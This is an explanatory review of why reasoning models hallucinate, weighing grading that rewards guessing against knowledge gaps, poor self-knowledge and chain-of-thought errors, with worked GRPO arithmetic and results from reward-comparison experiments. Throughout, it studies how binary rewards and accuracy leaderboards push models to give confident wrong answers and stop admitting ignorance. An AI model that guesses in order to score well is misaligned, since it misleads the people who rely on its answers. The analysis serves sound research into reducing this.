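# How much of the hallucination of reasoning models is explained by grading that rewards guessing

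## What is being explained, and by which causes?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Sometimes it produces a hallucination, which is a plausible but false statement presented as true. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. A chatbot that didn't know this could have replied "I don't know", but none of the three did.

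The same researchers had already offered an explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which compared language models to students who guess on a hard exam when they are unsure. In this literature, guessing means giving a specific answer that has a low chance of being right. Guessing raises a model's expected score if training and benchmarks (the standard tests on which developers compare models) score an admission of ignorance no better than a wrong answer. The grading-incentive account is the claim that models continue to hallucinate for this reason. There are at least three rival explanations, and comparing them requires some knowledge of how developers train these models.

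### How developers make a reasoning model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs a huge body of text through the model and adjusts its parameters (internal numbers) so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no true-or-false labels; the model gets examples of fluent language and has to approximate the language as a whole. The result is a base model. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, describe it as an initial chatbot that applies the next-word predictor repeatedly. Base models tend to be fairly well calibrated, meaning that their stated or implied confidence matches the share of their answers that are correct. If a well-calibrated model gives each of a thousand answers a probability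 of 70%, about 700 of them are right.

Everything after that is post-training. Developers use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The scores often reflect human preferences. Horokh and Rizzo note that one aim of post-training is to reduce hallucination, for instance by getting the model to express uncertainty.

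A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers usually train this behaviour through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe an unusually pure case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model wrote its reasoning and then a final answer, which a rule compared with the known solution. Apart from a check on the format, nothing in the reasoning affected the score. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's mean. During training, the model's success rate on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of thought grew to hundreds or thousands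 of tokens (words and pieces of words).

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes rewards that come from a simple checking rule as "objective, usually binary, and outcome-based". The grading-incentive account depends on the rewards being binary. A binary reward has one value for a correct answer and another for everything else, so "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer. A ternary reward is highest for a correct answer, lowest for a wrong one, and in between for "I don't know". Released reasoning models are also shaped by other training, however. DeepSeek-R1, which Guo and colleagues built after R1-Zero, went through two rounds of supervised fine-tuning and a further round of reinforcement learning that also used human preferences.

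### Correct, wrong or abstained

On a test question with a single right answer, a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or abstain, meaning that it declines because it does not have the answer. A wrong answer on such a test counts as a hallucination because the model could have abstained. The hallucination rate is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly, unless a benchmark defines it differently.

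Most leaderboards report only accuracy, the share of correct answers, which treats abstentions the same as errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI found that its o4-mini was slightly more accurate than the later GPT-5-thinking-mini but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Research papers have the same problem. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on factual questions. Accuracy rose in all four models whose developers had used both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and fell on average in the three trained with reinforcement learning alone. They interpreted the fall as more hallucination, which is plausible, but accuracy would also fall if the models abstained more often.

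Abstention is also different from refusing a request on safety grounds. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) separates the two because a refusal follows from a policy about what the model may say, whereas an abstention should follow from low confidence; scoring them together would make a test of ability harder to interpret. Some replies, such as "I would guess 1987", don't fit neatly into any of the three outcomes, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three-way split is deliberately simple.

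Any way of scoring correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions implies a confidence threshold. If the model's probability of being right is above the threshold, answering scores better on average than abstaining. With one point for a correct answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for an abstention, the threshold is 50%. Under plain accuracy, it is zero. The model usually can't tell which scoring rule applies, so Kalai and colleagues propose the open rubric, a test question that states how each outcome will be scored.

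### The candidate causes

According to the grading-incentive account, a model could abstain but has learned in training not to. Binary rewards never favour "I don't know" over a wrong answer, and developers then choose between candidate models largely by accuracy, which does not favour abstaining either.

The simplest alternative explanation is a knowledge gap, meaning a fact that the model cannot produce because it did not store the fact during pretraining, or stored it too weakly to recall. For example, if a person's birthday appears only once in the training text and the model did not store it, the model cannot work it out, because birthdays don't follow a pattern.

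Another factor is self-knowledge, or metacognition, a model's ability to tell, before or after answering, whether it is likely to be right. If that ability is poor, rewarding the model for abstaining helps little, because it cannot identify the questions it should decline to answer.

The remaining candidate cause is the chain of thought. *REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to reflect and abstain, separates knowledge hallucination from reasoning hallucination, in which the model has the facts it needs but one flawed step leads to a wrong conclusion. A longer chain has more steps that could be flawed, but also more room to correct them.

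### Four meanings of "explain"

Whether these causes are rival explanations depends on what is being explained. Kalai and colleagues attribute the origin of false statements to pretraining, not grading. They prove that pretraining, even on error-free text, leaves a calibrated base model with a minimum rate of false statements about arbitrary facts such as birthdays. Their theory therefore includes knowledge gaps, so the objection that a model never learned a fact does not contradict it.

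Why hallucination rose in some reasoning models is a different question. In the system card (safety document) for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported that o3 hallucinated at a rate of 33% on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. The rise did not occur in every reasoning model. In OpenAI's tests on prompts that call for long factual answers, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3.

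Only something that changed between one model and the next can explain a rise in hallucination. Leaderboards that rank by accuracy are older than reasoning models, so they cannot explain the rise alone unless developers began to rely on them more. Large-scale reinforcement learning with binary rewards is newer and is a more likely cause. Ravikumar distinguishes the signal that trains a model from the benchmark scores developers use to select one for release. These are separate incentives even though both give abstention a zero, so evidence that a binary reward suppresses abstention in the laboratory does not establish that leaderboards do so in the industry.

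Leaderboards matter more for explaining why hallucination persists even though developers have had techniques that reduce it for years. Kalai and colleagues use the grading incentive to explain this. When a technique makes a model abstain if unsure, the model loses some lucky guesses and its accuracy drops, so a developer who selects on accuracy has a reason to leave the technique out.

Finally, one may want to know what would remove hallucinations, and a remedy need not undo the original cause. Horokh and Rizzo point out that a model that only replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, and such a model need not have learned any facts. Conversely, even if binary rewards drove out abstention, a better reward might fail to restore it, for example if the earlier training also damaged the model's self-knowledge.

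### Counting the wrong answers

A piece of bookkeeping helps to keep the causes apart. Divide the questions in a test into those that the model cannot answer and those that it can. Then

wrong answers = (questions the model cannot answer) × (share of these it answers anyway) × (chance the guess is wrong) + (questions it can answer) × (slip rate)

where the slip rate is the share of answerable questions on which the model gives a wrong answer all the same.

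In an invented example, a model does not know the answers to 60 of 100 test questions. It guesses on 90% of those anyway, and 90% of the guesses are wrong, which makes 60 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 48.6 wrong answers. It also gets 5% of the other 40 questions wrong, which adds 2. In total, it gives about 51 wrong answers and about 43 correct ones (about five of them lucky guesses), and abstains on 6 questions.

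Knowledge gaps determine how many questions the model cannot answer. The grading incentive affects the share of these that it answers anyway. Poor self-knowledge also affects that share, because a model that cannot distinguish the 60 questions from the 40 can guess less only by also abstaining on questions it would have got right. Errors along the chain of thought count mainly toward the slip rate. But reasoning may also raise the share of unanswerable questions that the model answers, since Huang and colleagues suspect that when the fact is missing, extra reasoning "merely rationalizes an unsupported prediction". The chance that a guess is wrong depends mostly on the question. It is three in four for a blind guess among four options and 364 in 365 for a birthday, and partial knowledge lowers it.

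With the same invented numbers, if the model answers only 20% of the questions beyond its ability, wrong answers fall from about 51 to about 13. Correct answers also fall, from about 43 to about 39, because the model makes fewer lucky guesses. Its score would therefore drop on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers.

"Cannot answer" is hard to define. As a working definition, Huang and colleagues sample 16 answers from the model and treat the question as beyond it if none is correct. They note that the result depends on the model's current state and the number of samples, and that it does not prove the knowledge is absent from the parameters. The definition also works badly where guessing is easy. Sixteen independent blind guesses at a four-option question will include the right option about 99% of the time, so a question about which the model has no information would almost always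 count as answerable.

It is also hard to say *how much* of hallucination a cause explains, because the first part of the formula is a product. If the invented model stopped guessing altogether, it would give 2 wrong answers instead of 51, so its willingness to guess could be said to explain 96% of the problem. If the model instead learned every missing fact and kept its 5% slip rate, it would give 5 wrong answers, so knowledge gaps could be said to explain 90%. Both figures are right, and they add up to far more than 100% because most of the wrong answers required both a missing fact and a guess. A percentage for any one cause therefore means little unless we specify which term would change, by how much, and what would happen to the others.

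## Why would grading by correct answers alone teach a model to guess?

The grading-incentive account concerns one term in that formula, the share of questions beyond the model's ability that it answers anyway. Kalai and colleagues presented the account in a 2025 preprint and again in Nature in April 2026. It rests on exam arithmetic so short that they call the proof trivial. The arithmetic holds for any test-taker that wants the highest score, but its implications are less obvious for a language model, which usually isn't told how its answer will be graded.

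### Why abstaining never pays under binary grading

Take a single test question with a finite number of plausible replies, some of which are abstentions. A grader is binary if it gives every reply either 0 or 1, gives at least one reply a 1, and gives every abstention a 0. The model knows that the grading is binary but not which replies earn the point. It has only a probability, for each reply, that the grader will accept it. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice, whatever those probabilities are:

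1. An abstention scores 0 under every possible binary grader, so its expected score is 0.
2. A specific answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so its expected score equals its probability of being right.
3. At least one specific answer is right, so the probabilities of all the specific answers add up to at least 1.
4. A finite list of numbers that adds up to at least 1 cannot consist entirely of zeros. Some specific answer therefore has an expected score above 0, which beats abstaining.

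If a model has no information about someone's birthday, guessing any date has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores zero. A vague but true answer such as "sometime in autumn" also scores zero if the question asks for a date, whereas "September 30" might be marked correct. The proof doesn't depend on how the model arrived at its probabilities, so it also covers reasoning models and models that search the web. If the search or the chain of thought turns up nothing useful, guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining.

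The third step assumes that a right answer exists. If a question has a false premise and the grader rejects every specific answer, guessing and abstaining both score 0, so the proof gives no reason to prefer either.

The proof also doesn't establish how much guessing raises a score. Suppose a test asks for 1,000 birthdays, and a model knows nothing about any of them. If it guesses, it gets about three right and 997 wrong. Under plain accuracy, it then ranks above an otherwise identical model that abstains. If it guessed on 1,000 four-option questions it knew nothing about, it would get about 250 right. The reward for guessing is therefore far larger on multiple-choice tests than on open questions about names and dates.

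### What a penalty for wrong answers changes

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs *L* points, while a correct answer still earns 1 and an abstention 0. If the model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected score for giving it is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is above 0 when *p* × (1 + *L*) is greater than *L*, which means *p* must be greater than the confidence threshold, *L*/(1 + *L*). The last column below gives the expected score of a model that answers when it is 60% sure.

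| Penalty *L* | Confidence threshold | Expected score for answering at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

An examiner can set a particular threshold *t* by making the penalty *t*/(1 − *t*). (The preprint mistakenly lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%. The formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 sets the threshold at two thirds.) Only the relative spacing of the three scores matters, so giving half a point for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer also sets the threshold at 50%. Exams for people have long used such rules. Kalai and colleagues mention several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT.

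Even a small penalty for wrong answers can change how models rank. Kalai and colleagues report that on SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly. If each wrong answer lost a twentieth of a point, o4-mini would score about 20.3 out of 100 and the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini would move ahead with about 20.7. With a penalty of a full point, they would score −51 and −4. These calculations assume the models' answers would stay the same, but a model that knew about the penalty might have answered differently.

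Horokh and Rizzo report that in 2026 Anthropic used a net score of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Under this score, a model that is 51% sure still does better by answering. They object that the score treats all errors alike, though a wrong estimate of an elevator's capacity matters more than a wrong expansion of the abbreviation PGGB. No single penalty suits both, which is one reason to state the penalty in the question, as an open rubric does. When the penalty is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher depends on what the penalty is. Stating it allows one model, in principle, to do best at every penalty by abstaining whenever its confidence is too low, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration.

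A model needs self-knowledge to meet such a threshold, but it needs much less under binary grading. To maximise accuracy, it only has to find the most likely answer, whether that answer has a 5% or a 95% chance of being right. Binary grading therefore provides little incentive to improve the model's self-knowledge. Poor self-knowledge may partly result from the same incentive, which makes these two explanations harder to separate.

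### Do influential benchmarks work this way?

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined how influential benchmarks score a model that declines to answer. They took the tests in two general leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and added SWE-bench, in which models fix bugs in real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions from dozens of fields. After removing duplicates, they had ten benchmarks.

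Nine of the ten benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". They include GPQA (a multiple-choice science test), two collections of competition mathematics, and IFEval (which checks whether a model follows instructions). SWE-bench gives zero both to a faulty repair and to a reply that admits uncertainty. At the time, every model scored below 30% on Humanity's Last Exam, so how it graded abstention mattered for most of its questions. That exam also reports a calibration error, but this is a poor substitute for counting hallucinations, because a model that got every question wrong and gave its confidence as 0% each time would have a perfect calibration score.

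The one partial exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its scoring guide gives a 3 or 4 to a reply that does not meaningfully help, and a 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues infer from this wording that an admission of ignorance may score below a hallucination even here, but they did not measure the scores of actual replies. They also note that several of the ten benchmarks use a language model as the grader, and that such graders sometimes accept long wrong answers. A guess's expected score is therefore slightly higher than its chance of being right.

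Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues chose them for their influence. HELM contains hundreds of evaluations, some of which accept "I don't know". One test of social bias, for example, asks which of two people planted a bomb when there is no evidence against either, so "I don't know" is the correct answer. Still, influence is a sensible criterion, because developers have little reason to tune models to scores that nobody looks at. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, included GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. However, the review describes benchmarks as of mid-2025, and Anthropic's net score suggests that at least one developer has since begun to count wrong answers separately.

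### Two channels from scores to behaviour

Ravikumar distinguishes the signal that trains a model from the benchmark scores that guide developers. Grading can therefore encourage guessing both through training and through how developers select models. A company could penalise wrong answers in training and still choose which models to release by their accuracy, or do the reverse. The review of ten benchmarks is evidence only about how developers select models.

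Kalai and colleagues attribute guessing mainly to how developers select models. In OpenAI's summary of their preprint, they accept that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but argue that accuracy scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess. They also explain in the preprint why adding a good hallucination benchmark would not be enough. If a model begins too many replies with "Certainly", a single test for that habit can fix it, because dropping the word barely affects scores on other tests. Abstaining, however, lowers scores on nearly every test that a developer runs, so the gain on one hallucination benchmark has to outweigh many small losses elsewhere.

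This is plausible, but the preprint has no data on how developers choose. The SimpleQA figures are a partial counterexample, because OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it abstained on 52% of the questions and was two points less accurate than o4-mini. SimpleQA isn't one of the ten benchmarks in the review, so the lost points may have done OpenAI little harm. Still, developers evidently have some freedom to release a model that abstains, despite the pressure from leaderboards.

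### The training channel in a single update

The training channel does not require anyone to look at a leaderboard, and its effect can be worked out by hand for GRPO, the method that samples a group of answers to each question and compares them. GRPO gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the whole reply, including its chain of thought, more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change.

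Suppose a group of four replies contains one correct answer, two wrong answers and one abstention. The binary rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each of the other three gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. GRPO therefore penalizes the abstention exactly as much as each wrong answer.

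If the group instead contains three wrong answers and one abstention, all four binary rewards are 0, so no reply differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. With a ternary reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, the mean is −0.75 and the standard deviation is again 0.433. The abstention then has an advantage of +1.73.

| Group of four | Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstention |
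|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, 2 wrong, 1 abstention | Binary | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1 correct, 2 wrong, 1 abstention | Ternary | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 |
| 3 wrong, 1 abstention | Binary | – | 0 | 0 |
| 3 wrong, 1 abstention | Ternary | – | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 3 correct, 1 abstention | Binary | +0.58 | – | −1.73 |
| 3 correct, 1 abstention | Ternary | +0.58 | – | −1.73 |

With this ternary reward, the abstention has a positive advantage exactly when the group contains more wrong answers than correct ones, so the same 50% threshold applies within a single training update. If the model answers correctly three times and abstains once, both rewards discourage the abstention equally.

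*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two replies, an abstention and a hallucination. Its binary reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, so both replies score −1. This reward produces the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0, because GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. When they trained a model with this reward, abstention quickly fell to nearly zero.

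How strongly a right-or-wrong reward discourages abstention depends on how often the model is right. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact advantages for such rewards. If *k* of the *G* replies in a group are correct, each of the others has an advantage of −√(*k*/(*G* − *k*)). An abstention counts as incorrect, so in a group of 16 it gets about −0.26 if one reply is correct, −1 if eight are correct and −3.87 if the other fifteen are all correct. The reward therefore discourages abstention most on questions the model nearly always gets right, where it should have answered anyway, and much less on questions it only occasionally gets right by luck.

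Two popular variants of GRPO change the size of these numbers but not the direction. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so in the group with one correct answer, two wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention gets −0.25 instead of −0.58. *DAPO* (2025) introduced a method that replaces questions on which the sampled answers are all correct or all wrong, to avoid wasting computation. Every question in the batch then has at least one correct answer in its group, so with a binary reward every abstention has a negative advantage.

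### From questions the model sometimes gets right to those it never does

A binary reward directly discourages abstention only on questions the model sometimes answers correctly. It has no direct effect on questions the model always gets wrong, where "I don't know" would be most useful. Training with this reward can explain hallucination on those questions only if the model learns to guess on easier questions and carries that habit over to harder ones.

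In practice the boundary is less sharp, because a large group is more likely to include a lucky guess. The preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo et al., 2025) gives a group size of 16 for R1-Zero. If each sample has a 5% chance of being right, 56% of such groups contain at least one correct answer. Even blind guesses at a birthday would produce a correct date in about 4% of groups. In a group with a single lucky guess, the guess and the reasoning that led to it get an advantage of +3.87, while any abstention gets −0.26. But groups that are all correct or all wrong have no effect, and Bay and Yearick calculate from the solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems that these would make up 44% of groups of eight.

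The habit of guessing may spread beyond the questions used in training, because "I don't know" is the same reply to every question. Training can make that reply less likely thousands of times, across thousands of questions. A wrong answer usually belongs to one question, so making it less likely has little effect on the model's answers to others. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) offers some evidence for this. After four models were trained on answerable mathematics problems, they abstained far less often on unanswerable questions, including factual ones.

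Actual training runs include other influences. R1-Zero's reward gave equal weight to correctness and format, but a wrong answer and an "I don't know" would earn the same format reward if both used the required format. *DeepSeek-R1* also describes a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, which might preserve an existing habit of abstaining. But the penalty was small, and the developers replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so any such protection would have faded. The human-preference rewards for DeepSeek-R1 itself applied only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final round. They could favour either admitting uncertainty or sounding confident, and the arithmetic for binary rewards does not determine which.

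### A score-maximiser and a real model

The optimality proof shows that grading by correct answers alone favours guessing, but not how strongly it pushes a model to guess. The proof describes a test-taker that always maximises its expected score. Such a test-taker would guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right as readily as with a 9-in-10 chance, because either has a higher expected score than the zero given for not answering. Kalai and colleagues don't claim to have shown that language models behave this way, and Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk about the preprint. Training makes a limited number of small adjustments to a model, so a weak incentive may have little effect before training ends.

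A model that maximised its score would also change its behaviour when the rules changed, and models often don't. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They suggest that language models are always in "test-taking" mode, which would make them guess out of habit even when a user invites them to abstain. But a model that couldn't tell that it didn't know the date would also guess, and so might one that had learned from its pretraining text that a date usually follows a question about a birthday. Three replies from one model are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

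In OpenAI's summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, hallucination originates in pretraining and persists only "partly" because of the incentives that evaluation creates. The size of that part cannot be calculated from the scoring rule. The most direct way to measure the effect of grading during training is to train the same model twice and change only the reward.

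## What happens to abstention when only the training reward changes?

Wei and colleagues made this comparison with two ordinary chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used GRPO to train copies of each on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark, one with a binary reward and another with a ternary reward. The only difference was that an abstention scored −1 under the binary reward and 0 under the ternary reward. The prompt asked the models to reason step by step and to reply "I don't know" if they were uncertain.

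The tests covered CRAG and three benchmarks that supplied no training questions: NaturalQuestions, where most questions need a single fact, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, where questions require combining several. The table gives averages over all four benchmarks for models answering without documents. It also includes copies of the models trained by supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers.

| Model | Further training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
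|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ternary reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
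| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% |

Binary reward cut Qwen's 16% abstention rate by about 15 percentage points, while its right answers rose by about 6 points and its wrong answers by about 9. Llama's abstention rate also fell by about 15 points, while its right answers rose by roughly 5 points and its wrong answers by 10. These are net changes, so individual questions may have moved in other directions. Binary reward made both models hallucinate more, but most of the errors were there already. The added wrong answers are about 13% of all the wrong answers Qwen gave after training, and 16% of Llama's.

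Those shares cover only this round of training. The developers had already post-trained both models, which may have discouraged abstention before Wei and colleagues began.

Compared with no further training, ternary reward cut Qwen's wrong answers by 48.5 points, more than five times the increase from binary reward. It cut Llama's by 32.6 points, about three times the increase from binary reward. Ternary reward could also remove errors that have other causes, so its success doesn't show that binary reward produced the errors it removes.

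The share of questions answered correctly fell only slightly, by about 4 points for Qwen and 1 for Llama. If Qwen had abstained at random until it answered only 31.5% of the questions, it would have answered about 8.5% of all questions correctly instead of 18.6%. It evidently had some ability to tell which questions to decline, but binary reward had given it no credit for doing so.

Binary reward also removed nearly all abstention on questions the model never gets right, where it gives no direct training signal. Wei and colleagues selected CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, even with web pages to consult. The binary-trained Llama gave wrong answers to nearly all of them, whereas the ternary-trained one abstained on 84.5%. This fits the idea that training a model to guess on easier questions also makes it guess on harder ones.

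### Raising the reward for abstention in steps

If the reward controls abstention, intermediate rewards should produce intermediate amounts of it. Wei and colleagues tried two more values for the abstention reward, keeping +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With the binary and ternary rewards, that makes four to compare. The results below are for Llama on CRAG with web pages to consult. Before training, Llama answered 48.8% of questions correctly and 43.5% incorrectly, and abstained on 7.7%.

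| Reward for abstaining | Confidence threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (binary) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 (ternary) | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model abstains more with each increase in the reward for abstaining. Raising that reward from −1 to −0.5 reduces wrong answers by 12.6 percentage points and right answers by 2.6. At −0.5, abstaining is still penalized, but less than a wrong answer, which is enough to make the model abstain twice as often as it did before training.

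*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on medical entrance exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". With an abstention reward of −0.5, neither of the two models ever abstained. This is expected, because a blind guess among four options has the same expected reward (0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5), so abstaining never has an advantage. At −0.25, both models abstained on about 7% of the questions. At 0, Granite-3.3-2B abstained on 78% and Qwen3-4B on 16%, and at +0.3 the figures were 100% and 41%. The test set had only about 100 questions, so any of these percentages could be off by several points, but the overall trend is far larger.

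The two models' different accuracy may explain why they responded so differently. Before training, Granite was right on about 48% of the questions it answered, just under the 50% threshold that an abstention reward of 0 implies. Below that threshold, a model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones earns the most reward by abstaining on everything. Qwen was right on about 71% of the questions it answered, so abstaining on everything would have greatly reduced its reward.

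Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a version of this rule directly. Suppose "I don't know" always earns a fixed reward and a correct answer earns a larger one. Training should keep the model answering if its success rate, multiplied by the reward for a correct answer, exceeds the reward for abstaining. One of their tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B on grade-school math problems, which it answered correctly about 70% of the time before training. In every run that met this condition, the model ended up abstaining on fewer than 80% of the problems.

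Rewards can also unintentionally change how often a model abstains. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B on mathematics with several rewards for stating confidence accurately. Before training, the model abstained on about 3% of test questions. After training with logarithmic loss or the Brier score, two standard ways of scoring a stated probability, it abstained on about 99%. With another reward, it abstained on under 1%.

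### When binary reward lowers the number of wrong answers

Losing abstentions and giving more wrong answers are different things. Since every reply is right, wrong or an abstention,

change in wrong answers = abstentions lost − right answers gained

Training with a binary reward usually improves accuracy and suppresses abstention, so the number of wrong answers can rise or fall. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison of binary and ternary rewards with the same two chat models, but trained them on NaturalQuestions. Binary reward reduced abstention to zero in both models. Wrong answers fell on all four test benchmarks for Llama and rose on all four for Qwen. The table shows the NaturalQuestions results from *KARL* alongside the four-benchmark averages from Wei and colleagues.

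| Experiment with binary reward | Abstentions lost | Right answers gained | Change in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, Qwen, no documents | 15.1 | 5.9 | +9.2 |
| Wei and colleagues, Llama, no documents | 14.8 | 4.6 | +10.2 |
| Wei and colleagues, Qwen, with documents | 12.9 | 9.3 | +3.6 |
| Wei and colleagues, Llama, with documents | 8.1 | 14.5 | −6.4 |
| Gao and colleagues, Qwen | 32.5 | 14.0 | +18.5 |
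| Gao and colleagues, Llama | 6.0 | 17.6 | −11.6 |

(All figures are percentage points.) In the two rows where errors fell, Llama rarely abstained to begin with and had a lot of room to improve its accuracy. When it had documents to consult, binary reward probably taught it to find the answer in them more often. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the training questions came from the same benchmark as the test questions, which may have helped in a similar way.

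The formula also implies that binary reward, by suppressing abstention, can add no more wrong answers than the model previously had abstentions. Lost abstention can therefore explain the whole 17-point rise in hallucination from o1 to o3 on PersonQA only if o1 abstained on at least 17% of the questions.

How often a model abstains before training depends partly on the experimental set-up. Untrained, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 32.5% of NaturalQuestions in the set-up of Gao and colleagues but on only 12.2% in that of Wei and colleagues. Different prompts may account for much of the gap. A prompt that produces more abstentions leaves more for binary reward to remove, so the measured harm of binary reward depends partly on the prompt.

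### Supervised fine-tuning also teaches models to answer everything

In the first table, supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers, which uses no reward, gave the worst results. It reduced abstention to zero in both models and raised Qwen's wrong answers to 78.7%, compared with 70.6% under binary reward. Gao and colleagues also found zero abstention after supervised fine-tuning, with 69.9% wrong answers for Qwen on NaturalQuestions and 60.0% for Llama.

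Supervised fine-tuning doesn't grade the model's guesses, but if every example pairs a question with an answer, the model never sees a case where it should write "I don't know". Wei and colleagues suggest that training on answers the model doesn't know encourages it to produce content beyond its knowledge. Such training withholds credit from abstention, as a reward that favors guessing does, so a defender of the grading-incentive account could extend the account to cover it. The account would then include which examples developers collect as well as how they score answers, and changing only the reward would leave those examples as they were.

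Better training examples can reverse the effect. A method called R-Tuning samples many answers to each training question, replaces the reference answer with "I don't know" if none is correct, and then fine-tunes the model as usual. In tests by Wei and colleagues, this cut Qwen's wrong answers to 11.3%, lower than with ternary reward, but right answers also fell to 9.8%.

The 78.7% probably overstates what supervised fine-tuning does in practice. The fine-tuned Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 83.0% to 16.3%, probably because it had learned to give bare answers without working through the problems. Some of its added errors on factual questions may therefore come from not reasoning before it answers, a problem developers avoid by fine-tuning on fuller replies.

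A more realistic test uses the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested these copies on 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others lack necessary information, such as a dog's weight when the question is what dose of medicine to give it. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A reply also counts as an abstention if it points out what is missing or gives only a heavily qualified answer.

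Recall on most kinds of question tended to rise during supervised fine-tuning and the next stage, which trains on human preferences. The exception was questions whose context lacked key details, where recall dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues think the fine-tuning data contained too few such questions. Recall fell after the last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards on mathematics and instruction-following. Results for the 70-billion-parameter version were consistent with these.

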